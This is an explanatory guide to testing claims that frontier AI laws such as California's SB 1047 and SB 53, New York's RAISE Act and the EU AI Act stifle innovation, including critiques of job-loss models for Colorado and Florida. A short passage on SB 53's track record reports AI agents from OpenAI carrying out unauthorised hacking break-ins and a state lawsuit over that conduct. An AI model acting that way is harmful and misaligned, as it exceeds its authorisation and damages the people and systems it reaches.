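# How to Check Claims That AI Safety Regulation Stifles Innovation

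## What is claimed, and about which rules

Since 2023 the European Union and several US states have written laws for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These laws, or frontier AI rules, typically require developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, describe each new model when it comes out and report serious incidents to a government office. Companies, trade associations and think tanks have objected that the laws do more harm than good, usually saying that they stifle innovation. That phrase covers several different predictions, which need different evidence and which people have made about laws that have little in common.

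### Three claims and their authors

Much of the argument dates from 2024, when California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have put safety duties on the developers of very large models. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a web page that Chamber of Progress published while the bill was pending, contains an example of every claim. Chamber of Progress is a trade association funded by technology companies.

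The AI Alliance warned that the bill "would slow innovation, thwart advancements in safety and security" and undermine California's growth. IBM and Meta launched the Alliance in December 2023 to promote open AI development. Both build general-purpose models, and the bill might well have covered Meta's largest, so the Alliance was speaking for companies with money at stake.

Chamber of Progress claimed that rules drive firms away, writing that SB 1047 was "encouraging tech companies to flee the state" and take their tax revenue with them. The group shares its funders' interest in the outcome.

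The closest example here of a claim that rules weaken national security comes from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, which said the bill "risks jeopardizing America's global AI leadership". The Foundation develops no models and faced no fines. Its stake was its policy position and, behind that, its donors, whom a careful reader would look up. Its statement is about leadership, and becomes a claim about security only if we assume that a rival would use America's lost lead to do harm. The White House came closer to stating that assumption in America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) compares nine sets of frontier rules and commitments, describes the administration's aim as winning a global AI race, above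 all against China. The administration also has a stake, because it wants federal preemption, meaning a US law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. If a developer moves from San Francisco to Austin, California loses tax revenue, but the United States loses no AI capability. If a safety report delays a release by three weeks, innovation slows a little, but no developer has left the country and a foreign competitor that was six months behind is still behind.

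Supporters of regulation also make causal claims. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* holds that structured supervision can coexist with innovation "and even support" it, and cites regulators' test schemes for new financial products. Like the AI Alliance's claim, this is a prediction about the economy, and it comes with no more numbers. Supporters can also have a stake in the outcome, because a rule that costs one company little may cost its competitors more. Anthropic endorsed the final text of SB 53, the law California passed a year after SB 1047 failed, and noted that the requirements largely matched what it already did.

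### The rules

The table lists the laws that come up most often, as they stood in early December 2026. The entries on the three state frontier laws are based on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). CSIS is the source for SB 1047 and the European thresholds, and Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) is the source for Colorado. The penalties for SB 1047 are those in the bill as the legislature passed it, and the European penalties are those in Article 101 of the AI Act. "Operations" are the additions and multiplications a computer performs while training a model.

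| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million; some fine-tuned versions; also operators of computing clusters | Safety protocol, means of shutting a model down, outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute; 30% for repeat violations | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
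| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Public risk framework, report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger), whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As SB 53, for models with a link to New York; exempts academic research | As SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours, registration with the state, no whistleblower clause | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Signed 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026; starts 1 January 2027 |
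| Illinois SB 315 | As SB 53, for models with a link to Illinois | As New York, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Signed July 2026; starts 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Basic duties from 10²³ operations; heavier ones from 10²⁵, or if the EU's AI Office designates the model | Documentation and copyright policy; in the upper tier also evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties apply since August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
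| Colorado SB 24-205 | No computing threshold; any AI that is a substantial factor in decisions on jobs, loans, insurance, healthcare and the like | Avoid discrimination, keep a risk policy, carry out impact assessments, notify consumers | $20,000 per violation | Never took effect; SB 26-189 replaced it in May 2026 and starts 1 January 2027 |

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice spells out how a developer can meet the Act's broadly worded duties. It is stricter than the Act in places. For instance, signatories promise outside evaluation of their most capable models, unless a model closely resembles one already known to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. According to CSIS, industry objected that this went beyond the law.

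A claim about one rule in the table can't be assumed to hold for another. SB 1047 would have covered computing providers and auditors as well as developers, and it required a shutdown capability that none of the later state laws contains. Experts told CSIS that even European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time. SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes it as a way to produce evidence for later policy, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies check it. Opinion at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, shows how much a verdict can depend on a law's design. In 2024 its senior fellow Will Rinehart called SB 1047 "probably illegal", in a passage that Chamber of Progress reprinted.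 In 2026 AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, by John Bailey, called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes this fast. Rinehart and Bailey may simply disagree, but they were judging different kinds of law.

Versions of the same law differ too. Brookings gives the penalties in New York's RAISE Act as $10 million and $30 million, which match the bill the legislature passed in June 2025. The final amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million, so an estimate based on the earlier figures assumes penalties ten times too high.

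The state frontier laws cover very few companies, though counts differ. Brookings counts five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. CSIS, using outside estimates of training compute as of May 2026, found only three models above 10²⁶ operations, from two developers, xAI and OpenAI. I wouldn't rely heavily on either count, because developers do not always publish their training compute and the legal definition also counts later fine-tuning.

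SB 53 is the only one of the three state frontier laws with a track record, and that record is thin. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) covers a February allegation that OpenAI broke the law when it released a coding model. OpenAI denied the allegation. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), published in September, reports that the law did not cover that summer's break-ins by OpenAI's agents, and that Wiener thought it was a mistake to have settled for a narrower law than SB 1047. California sued OpenAI in November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports a further charge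 of obstructing the state's investigations, but does not mention SB 53. A reader can't count the suit as a burden imposed by that law, or as proof that the law works, without finding SB 53 in the complaint.

### Frontier rules and use-based rules

Colorado's law is the only use-based AI rule in the table, meaning that it regulates what people do with AI, such as hiring or lending, whatever model they use. A regional bank that screens loan applications with a small scoring program would have had duties under SB 24-205 but has none under SB 53. A developer that trains a model with 10²⁷ operations has duties under SB 53 even if no bank uses the model.

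The difference matters economically because the two kinds of rule apply to different organizations. A frontier rule imposes paperwork and some risk of fines on a handful of companies, most of them very large. A use-based rule applies to every employer, insurer, lender and hospital that uses software to help make decisions, so the cost per firm, even if small, has to be multiplied by thousands. Arnold & Porter warn that the definition of automated decision-making in Colorado's replacement law could even cover conventional scoring tools that nobody markets as AI.

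Much of the economic evidence in this debate is about use-based rules, but people cite it against frontier rules. They usually cite studies of what "AI regulation" would cost a state, or what "the EU AI Act" would cost Europe. The EU Act is especially easy to get wrong because it contains duties for general-purpose models as well as a much larger set of duties for high-risk uses. A 2026 Connecticut act also mixes the two kinds of rules, regulating AI in employment decisions and protecting whistleblowers at frontier developers. It is safer to classify each duty than the whole statute. An estimate of what impact assessments cost employers is not evidence of what it costs to publish a safety framework, even when one act requires both.

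Political arguments also blur this distinction. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, warned in July 2026 against a "patchwork" of state rules, it cited Colorado as its example. The complaint that companies face conflicting state laws may apply to hiring software but much less to frontier models, where California, New York and Illinois share a threshold and most of their definitions. The law firm Latham & Watkins tells clients that compliance programmes built for the California and New York laws should need only modest adjustments for Illinois, at least until the audits begin in 2028.

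### Counterfactuals, costs and sponsors

Claiming that a rule slowed something means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the rule. Nobody can directly observe the latter, which is called the counterfactual. Suppose investment in Californian AI companies falls by 10% in the year after a law takes effect. If it also fell by 10% in states with no such law, the law probably had little to do with it. If investment rose by 5% in those states, the difference needs explaining. The 10% fall alone doesn't show whether the law reduced investment. Nor would a rise rule that out, because investment can grow after a law takes effect and still be lower than it would have been.

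Compliance cost is what a company spends on staff time, fees and systems to meet a rule. Part of it may be business-as-usual cost, which the company would have paid anyway. If a developer employs three people at $200,000 a year each to write and maintain its safety framework, its compliance cost is $600,000 a year. If two of them were doing the same work before the law, the law has added $200,000 a year. This distinction matters a lot for frontier rules because much of their content comes from what developers had already promised to do. SB 53, for example, lets a developer put the required report inside the model card that most developers publish with a new model.

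A sponsored estimate is an economic figure produced or paid for by an organisation that has taken a position on the rule. If a chamber of commerce lobbies against a bill and then pays a consultancy to estimate how many jobs the bill would destroy, the result is a sponsored estimate. So is an advocacy group's calculation that the bill it campaigned for would cost almost nothing. The sponsor's preferred answer may have influenced the choice of assumptions, but that doesn't make the figure wrong, and some sponsored studies are more open about their assumptions than academic ones. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a developer to make an auditor's fee depend on the audit's findings, and forbids either of them to hold a financial interest in the other. Economists on either side of the debate over such laws are not bound by any comparable rule.

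### What "innovation" could mean

"Innovation" is the vaguest term in the argument. On the Chamber of Progress page alone, it appears alongside research progress, the fortunes of start-ups, economic growth and California's tax base. The word could mean at least five measurable things, and a rule can affect one without affecting another.

The most literal reading of "innovation" is model releases, meaning how many new models appear, how good they are and how soon they come out. A frontier rule affects releases directly, because the developer must publish its report before or when it releases the model. The rule could also affect the size of models, though the number of releases might not change. Brookings mentions the worry that developers will train models with just under 10²⁶ operations to avoid being covered by the law.

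Investment is the money that goes into AI companies and their computers. It responds to what investors expect, so it can change before a law takes effect or even passes. According to Brookings, venture capitalists had different views of SB 53. Some feared that buyers and funders would come to expect compliance even from companies the law exempts, while others had begun to treat good governance as a sign that a company was ready to grow.

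Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which excludes nearly every start-up. But a start-up that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish a basic report and disclose critical incidents. Frontier rules could also affect a start-up that builds on another company's model by changing that supplier's prices or terms.

Adoption means the use of AI by everyone other than its developers, and this is where use-based rules have their effect, good or bad. An employer required to do an impact assessment before screening job applications with AI may decide to keep reading them by hand. The law could have this effect without delaying any developer's next model.

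Most people would ultimately care about productivity, the output an economy gets from an hour of work. Productivity depends more on AI adoption than on releases, the effects take years to appear, and many other things influence it. A forecast that a state frontier law will lower productivity assumes that the law raises a developer's costs, that the developer then releases less or charges more, that businesses use less AI as a result, and that their output suffers. Any of these steps can fail, and readers can't check them if the forecast gives only the final figure.

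## Deciding whether a claim can be checked

A forecast about a law is checkable if someone can say in advance what result would prove it wrong. The forecast needs to include a particular rule, a measured outcome, the size or at least the direction of the effect, a date, and a comparison with what would have happened without the rule. Most public claims about AI laws lack several of these. A reader can often fill in the missing parts, then ask whether the person who made the claim would accept the completed version.

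### Rewriting a vague claim

Checking the claim "this bill will kill innovation in California" requires specifying one version of one law, such as SB 53 as Governor Newsom signed it, and replacing "innovation" with something countable, such as venture investment. The claim could then become "SB 53 will reduce venture investment in AI companies based in California."

That sentence could turn out to be false, but a drop of 0.1% would make it true, and nobody uses "kill" to mean a drop that small. The claim needs a size, such as 10%, and a date, such as 2027. It also needs a comparison group. States without a frontier AI law are an obvious choice, which rules out New York and Illinois. The claim then becomes: "In 2027, venture investment in AI companies based in California will be at least 10% lower than if it had grown since 2025 as fast as in states without a frontier AI law."

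Suppose Californian AI companies raised $100 billion in 2025, and investment in the comparison states grew by 20% between 2025 and 2027. California's benchmark for 2027 is then $120 billion, and the claim holds if Californian AI companies raised $108 billion or less that year.

The rewriter chose the 10% figure and the 2027 date, so if investment ends up 6% below the benchmark, the original speaker can fairly say they never claimed 10%. It is better to ask the speaker for a number. If they won't accept any number, the claim was too vague to check.

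Words like "could" and "risks" make a claim hard to check. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* warned of consequences that "could stifle innovation", which stays true even if nothing happens. Adding a probability would make such a claim easier to check. One failed prediction doesn't refute a forecaster who gave it a 70% chance, but a long run of such failures would.

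### Four kinds of claim

Some claims are about what a law's text requires, and anyone with the right version can check them immediately. For example, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator wrote in a mid-2024 letter that under SB 1047 developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". About 140 start-ups signed the letter, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*.

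Other claims are forecasts about laws that never took effect. Chamber of Progress called SB 1047's threat of perjury charges "a surefire way to force developers to flee California". Newsom vetoed the bill, so no developer faced that threat and the forecast can't be checked against results. Forecasts of job losses from Colorado's original AI law can't be checked this way either, because the legislature replaced that law before it took effect.

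A forecast about a law's effects becomes testable once the law is in force. Some people worried that developers would keep their models just under SB 53's computing threshold. SB 53 is now in force, so a researcher can look for a cluster of models just below the threshold, though missing compute figures make this difficult.

The remaining claims are too vague to be proved wrong. Fortune (2024) quoted an open letter from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm known as a16z, which said that SB 1047 would "stifle open-source AI", meaning models that anyone can download and modify. The firm didn't say how large the effect would be or when it would happen. Supporters of the bill made vague claims too. Wiener wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that when people predict regulation will drive companies out of California, it "never works out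 that way", because the state's technology sector keeps growing. He didn't estimate how much the sector would have grown without regulation.

One paragraph can contain several kinds of claim. House Science Committee Democrats wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 would make developers add kill switches to their AI systems, which is a claim about the bill's text. They also forecast that developers would stop releasing open-source models. If they were wrong about the text, their reason for the forecast would be weaker, but that wouldn't show whether the forecast was correct.

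### What a veto does to a forecast

If a bill is vetoed, a forecast of what it would do as law can't be checked directly. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so AI companies that stayed in the state afterward are not evidence against the forecast that developers would leave if the bill became law. Opponents of the bill also can't credit the veto for the industry's later growth unless they show that the bill would have reduced it.

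Some forecasts can still be checked after a veto because they never depended on the law passing. If someone says a pending bill is already driving companies away, a researcher can look for companies that left while the legislature was debating it.

a16z made another forecast of this type in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter it sent to Wiener that August. The firm's funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers, so it had a large stake in the bill. It predicted that the number of covered models would "at least triple within the year". That depends on how much computing power developers use, whatever the governor decides. The trouble is the starting number. a16z counted three existing models above 3×10²⁵ operations, but the bill applied that figure only to fine-tuning, meaning further training of a model it already covered. For a new model the threshold was 10²⁶, and Wiener had written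 a month earlier that no publicly released model reached it. Three times zero is zero, so nobody can score the forecast as worded. A repaired version, in which nine models pass 3×10²⁵ operations by August 2025, is easy to score but no longer says how many models the bill would have covered.

A later, weaker law sometimes lets us check predictions about a vetoed bill. California's Assembly privacy committee, in *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor", SB 1047. Under SB 53, large developers publish safety documents similar to those SB 1047 would have required, and may redact them as SB 1047 would have allowed. SB 53 is therefore a fair test of the prediction that publishing these documents would give away trade secrets. It can't test the prediction that SB 1047's shutdown duty would end open-source releases, because it dropped that duty.

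If SB 53 turned out to drive developers away, SB 1047 would probably have done so too, since it demanded more. But finding no measurable harm from SB 53 would not rule out harm from a stricter law. The evidence is weakest for smaller companies, because SB 53 exempts them from most of its duties, whereas SB 1047 had no revenue test.

### The verdicts

The later sections use five verdicts:

- Borne out: the law took effect, the date has passed, and the outcome matches the claim once compared with a reasonable counterfactual. For a claim about text, the provision is there.
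- Not borne out: the law took effect and the date has passed, but the predicted outcome did not happen. For a claim about text, the provision is missing or means something else.
- Untested: the law never took effect, or the date is still to come.
- Untestable: no result would count against the claim as worded.
- Undetermined: the test has taken place, but the evidence is too thin or too mixed to decide.

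A claim about a bill can also be impossible to settle by reading the bill. Wiener wrote that SB 1047 applied to any developer doing business in California, while a16z objected that the bill contained no such condition. The final definition of a developer doesn't mention any place, so a court would have had to decide which developers the bill covered.

A verdict belongs to one version of a claim about one version of a law.

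### The versions of SB 1047

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, says opponents misdescribed the bill on four points: how sure developers had to be that a model was safe, what the perjury clause meant, what developers had to be able to shut down, and which developers the bill covered. Judging those disputes requires knowing which draft each person was describing. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) and the bill itself both list ten amended versions between introduction and final passage.

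The bill began in February as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The legislature soon changed "Systems" to "Models", and made important revisions to the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) on 16 April, 5 June and 20 June before finishing the text in August. The 20 June column below follows the amendments that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) printed with its analysis. A "hazardous capability" was, roughly, the ability to help cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

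| | 7 February | 5 June | 20 June | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or take on further duties | "Reasonable assurance" of no hazardous capability, or take on further duties | Exemption abolished; "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Perjury | Applies to a certificate that the model is safe | Also applies to yearly compliance certificates | Still applies to compliance certificates | No perjury clause |
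| Shutdown | All copies on devices in the possession of "a person" | Copies held by the original developer or a computing cluster's operator, with an exception for some licenses | "A covered model", and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
| Coverage | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | More than 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million | Also fine-tuning with 3×10²⁵ operations, at any cost | Fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million |

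### How certain developers had to be

The coalition letter published by the R Street Institute said developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused". No version in the table required a guarantee. In the February text, a developer that could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability was exempt from most other duties. One that couldn't was still allowed to train its model if it took precautions and no unreasonable risk remained.

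Chamber of Progress wrote that anyone developing a covered model had to affirm that it "does not have a hazardous capability and will not come close to possessing" one. Those words are in the 5 June version, but the group left out the phrase before them, "provide reasonable assurance that". In that version, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", so the text does not support the claim that developers had to guarantee safety.

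Opponents had a better point about timing. The bill asked for this judgment before training, when there was no model to test. Start-up founder Chris Lengerich thought that was impossible, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The California Chamber of Commerce called the requirement a "perpetual catch-22" that would prevent developers from training frontier models.

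The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), analyzing the bill in April, answered that developers only had to determine whether they could vouch for the model, and that most would probably find they couldn't and would continue training under the other duties. The bill's text supports this reading and does not support the claim that the bill prevented training. But the committee also conceded that few developers could have used the exemption before training, and it called the bill's wording "arguably overly vague". Two weeks later the legislature made the determination optional by changing "shall" to "may". In June the Assembly committee quoted the catch-22 objection with approval and removed the exemption, which solved the problem but left every developer of a covered model subject to all the duties.

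"Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" in August. Brookings thinks the misdescription of the old standard probably contributed to the change, and that the new standard was less demanding but legally more predictable.

### Perjury

California's perjury law doesn't support Y Combinator's claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Perjury requires a person to state something as true while knowing it is false, so an honest failure to foresee misuse doesn't qualify. From March the bill also protected developers who made a good-faith error about the exemption, if they reported it and stopped operating the model until they complied.

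But criminal liability was in the bill until August, and opponents who said only that it was there were right. a16z's podcast summary, *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, was more careful than Y Combinator. It said that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the regulator could lead to jail, which is correct if the misrepresentation was deliberate. *Block SB 1047*, an essay against the bill published by From the New World, quotes a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that put the clause's extra incarceration costs for counties at "hundreds of thousands of dollars."

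In its August letter, a16z accepted that perjury requires purposeful conduct but argued more narrowly that officers would have to swear to judgments, such as how likely a safety protocol was to fail, and might face charges for leaving out a remote danger. This is an untested forecast of how prosecutors would act. Brookings notes that perjury convictions are rare, though it also reports a concern that an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the clause.

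The final text requires a signed statement of compliance, but not under penalty of perjury. According to Brookings, lying in the statement would have brought civil liability instead.

### The shutdown duty

Developers of open-source models objected that they could not shut down copies that other people had downloaded. The February text, read literally, gave them good reason to worry. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies on every device in the possession of "a person", a term that included any individual or company. Brookings writes that versions before June had "unambiguously" required developer control, but that doesn't fit the February wording. Wiener believed the bill had never covered derivative models outside the developer's control, and that may well have been his intention.

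The legislature amended the definition three times. The 5 June version excluded copies obtained under licenses that the developer did not grant case by case. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* connects this change to the worries of open-source supporters. The Chamber of Commerce found the exception hard to interpret, and the Assembly committee replaced it. The new definition limited derivatives to those a developer controlled but still listed "a covered model" with no such limit, so the exclusion of released models was not quite as "crystal clear" as Wiener then said. Brookings considers the wording ambiguous and declines to call Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li's "kill switch" objection a plain misrepresentation. The August amendment added the missing limit.

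The February text supports the claim that developers had to be able to switch off other people's copies. The 20 June text is unclear on this point, and the final text does not support the claim. The forecast that open-source releases would stop is untested. The final bill could still have discouraged some releases, because a jury might have found that publishing a dangerous model without restrictions was a failure to take reasonable care.

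### Which developers the bill covered

Critics of the February version could fairly say that it might reach small companies. It set no minimum training cost, and it covered any model expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. As training becomes cheaper and more efficient, smaller developers can build such a model. The 5 June version removed the performance test and added the $100 million minimum. Wiener wrote that he had made the change to avoid covering start-ups by accident.

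In August a16z wrote that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Brookings lists this as a misrepresentation, but it was partly true. The bill's text at the time set a computing threshold for fine-tuning but no minimum cost. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, the 3×10²⁵ needed to reach the fine-tuning threshold would cost $30 million, which few small companies could afford. If computing became ten times cheaper, the same work would cost $3 million, and many more small companies could afford it. The final text added a $10 million minimum, which would exclude that $3 million work.

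a16z also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. That is not borne out, because the bill defined a developer as someone who trained or fine-tuned a model with computing power above the thresholds.

Wiener's statement that start-ups "aren't covered by the bill" was also too strong. The test was the cost of training a model, whatever the company's age or size. a16z pointed out that several start-ups it funded had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. They might not have spent that much on a single model, but a start-up that spent more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations to train one would have had the same duties as Google.

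## Taking apart the economic models of US state AI laws

In 2025, business groups and think tanks estimated that AI laws could cost Florida $38 billion a year and reduce employment by about 40,000 jobs in Colorado and 713,000 nationwide. Another group estimated that federal preemption would improve the federal budget by $600 billion over ten years. Each estimate depends mainly on one or two assumptions, and a reader who finds them can check the estimate without being an economist.

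A reader can test an economic model of a state AI law by tracing its headline number back to the input that produces it and checking whether that input is a measurement, a finding borrowed from another setting or the author's own guess. The reader can then change the input and see how far the headline number moves.

Suppose a consultancy reports that a state will lose 5,000 jobs because of a law, and its methods page shows that it assumed the law would raise business costs by 2%. If job losses in the model are proportional to the rise in costs, a 0.5% rise would mean 1,250 lost jobs. The consultancy's estimate that the state loses 2,500 jobs for every 1% rise in costs may be sound, but the consultancy did not estimate how much the law raises costs, which a legislator needs to know.

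### How a regional economic model works

A regional economic model is software that estimates how an assumed change, such as higher production costs, would affect a region's jobs and output. The best-known one in this debate comes from Regional Economic Models, Inc. (REMI). The user starts with a forecast of the state's economy without the policy and changes one or more inputs, and the software recalculates the forecast for each year. The estimated effect is the difference between the two forecasts.

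REMI's *Model Equations* (2021) describes thousands of simultaneous equations that link output, employment, population, prices and each region's market share. If a state's insurers face higher costs, they raise their prices, and some customers switch to insurers elsewhere. The state's insurers then need fewer workers. People who lose their jobs spend less in local shops, and some leave the state. Wages also fall a little, which lowers costs and offsets part of the loss.

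Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A state's insurers sell $10 billion of policies a year. Their costs and prices rise by 1%, and customers respond by buying 2% less, so sales fall by $200 million. If the industry employs one person for every $250,000 of sales, it cuts 800 jobs. If each of those jobs supported one more in the local economy, the state loses 1,600 jobs. If costs rise by 0.1% instead, the same steps give a loss of 160 jobs.

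None of these equations includes AI or a particular statute, so the user has to translate the law into a cost before the software can use it. Tom Kavet, a consultant who has used REMI for Vermont, told the University of Vermont undergraduates who wrote the Vermont Legislative Research Service's *Regional Economic Modeling* (2015) that 98% of good REMI work is researching inputs and specifying the model. When Vermont studied the closure of a nuclear plant, economists, energy experts and officials spent sixteen months agreeing on the data to enter.

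Governments misuse these models too. Vermont used REMI to evaluate payments to companies that promised new jobs, and assumed that no company would have created the jobs without the money. That assumption exaggerates the benefit by counting jobs that companies would have created anyway. The Mackinac Center's *The Model Facade* criticizes Michigan's economic development agency for claiming a return of more than $8 for every $1 while refusing to publish its REMI inputs.

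Opinions differ on the REMI software itself. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2016) compared types of models and rated REMI the most sophisticated, but warned that users might have to adjust its inputs a good deal. An economist quoted in Iowa State University's *Computer models that use "functional economic areas" framework of regional modelling* wrote that academics avoid it because of its "questionable theoretic foundations". Even someone who fully trusts REMI's equations still has to check what the user entered.

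### Colorado's 40,000 jobs

The Common Sense Institute is a Colorado research group that calls itself non-partisan and "a leading voice for free enterprise". In *Unintended Costs* (August 2025), its researchers Young, McKennie and Hereford ran the REMI economic model with several different inputs to estimate the effects of Colorado's SB 24-205, the use-based law on AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions.

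| What they changed | Jobs lost in 2030 | GDP lost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital growth falls by 17% | 328 | $61 million |
| Venture capital growth falls by 39.6% | 764 | $143 million |
| Companies pay $99.4 million more for human resources compliance | 1,480 | $171 million |
| The technology sector adds 40% less to GDP growth | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
| Production costs rise by 1% in six sectors | About 40,000 | Over $4 billion |

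The 40,000 figure comes from the last row. The six sectors are finance, housing, healthcare, education, insurance and legal services. Young and colleagues say they chose 1% because they wanted a conservative number, had little data available, and wanted to show that even a small burden could do a lot of damage. They are open about this, but none of these reasons is evidence that the law would raise costs by 1%.

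We can estimate how much money that 1% represents. In the human resources run, $99.4 million of extra cost eliminated 1,480 jobs. If jobs in the six sectors respond similarly, eliminating 40,000 of them would take about 27 times that cost, or $2.7 billion a year. The study counts about 990,000 people in the occupational groups that contain most of these sectors' workers, so the law would cost roughly $2,700 per worker per year. Young and colleagues cite the research firm Gartner's estimate that companies spend an average of $2,810 per employee on all their human resources work. The 1% assumption therefore implies that complying with one AI law would cost these sectors nearly as much as all their human resources work.

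This calculation is rough, because sectors differ in how many jobs they lose per dollar and the occupational groups don't match the six sectors exactly. But the study's own estimate for hiring and other employment decisions is far lower, at about $24 per worker. It is based on companies spending up to 10% more on human resources technology, which makes up 8.4% of the human resources budget. A bank would also have to assess its lending software and a hospital its diagnostic tools, so the full cost should be higher than $24, but it would have to be more than a hundred times higher to reach $2,700.

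Even the 10% figure is poorly supported. Young and colleagues connect it to a study that found language models could affect at least 10% of most workers' tasks. That finding is about what AI can do and has no obvious bearing on compliance costs.

REMI's results change almost in proportion to the assumed 1% cost increase. In the first two rows of the table, 39.6% is 2.33 times 17%, and 764 is 2.33 times 328. A cost increase of 0.1% would therefore mean a loss of about 4,000 jobs. The 1% also applies to each industry as a whole, including firms that never use AI for a covered decision. If firms with a quarter of an industry's costs used AI for covered decisions, their costs would have to rise by 4% to produce an industry average of 1%.

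The institute left out some things that would reduce the estimated loss. Companies would pay part of their compliance costs to lawyers, auditors and software suppliers in Colorado, who would hire people. REMI can include that spending if the user enters it, but Young and colleagues describe entering only the cost. They also say they generally did not study effects on consumers, so the estimate includes no benefit from preventing discrimination.

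They also read too much into one result. Insurance output rose in the first year of their simulation, and they suggested that companies were buying extra coverage to comply with the law. But the only change they describe making in that run was to raise insurers' own costs by 1%, with no new demand for coverage.

### From 764 jobs to 30,359

For AI developers, Young and colleagues relied on a study of European venture capital after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect. They applied its smallest estimate, a 17% fall in deals, to Colorado, where they started with $28 billion of expected GDP growth in 2026. At $10,426 of venture capital per $1 million of GDP, that growth would bring about $292 million of new venture investment. Cutting this by 17% would remove about $50 million and lead to a loss of 328 jobs by 2030. Using the European study's 39.6% fall in the money raised per deal instead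 gives a loss of 764 jobs, which they call "a more likely scenario".

They then rounded 39.6% to 40% and applied it to a much larger base, the technology sector's entire contribution to Colorado's GDP growth. The sector produces about 20% of the state's GDP. Estimated job losses rose from 764 to 30,359, almost forty times as many. The European study does not support this step, because it measured a fall in the money raised per venture deal, not in the growth of a whole sector. Most of the sector's revenue comes from customers, and established companies that no longer need venture capital earn much of it. If the law slowed the sector's growth by 4% instead of 40%, the loss would be about 3,000 jobs.

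The study's summary gives the 30,359 figure but leaves out 328 and 764. It also describes $8.9 billion as lost personal income, but the body of the study lists that amount as lost business sales and lost personal income as $4.1 billion.

Later users of the estimate left out its assumptions. The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), an opinion piece that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce reposted, attributes the $5.5 billion and 30,000 jobs to "one estimate". The passage omits an assumption that the numbers depend on, a 40% cut in the technology sector's growth.

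The forecast is untested because the law never took effect. The 40,000 figure also doesn't apply to the law's replacement, which Arnold & Porter describe as lighter and focused on disclosure.

### Florida's $38 billion

The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that wants a federal AI framework in place of state laws, published its estimate in June 2025. Longe's *The $38 Billion Mistake* assumes that AI rules would make businesses 1% less efficient. It also assumes that individual workers, especially high earners, would become less productive, but doesn't say by how much. The institute entered these assumptions into OG-USA, an open-source model of the US economy, and found that Florida's GDP would be 1.94% lower on average from 2026 to 2035.

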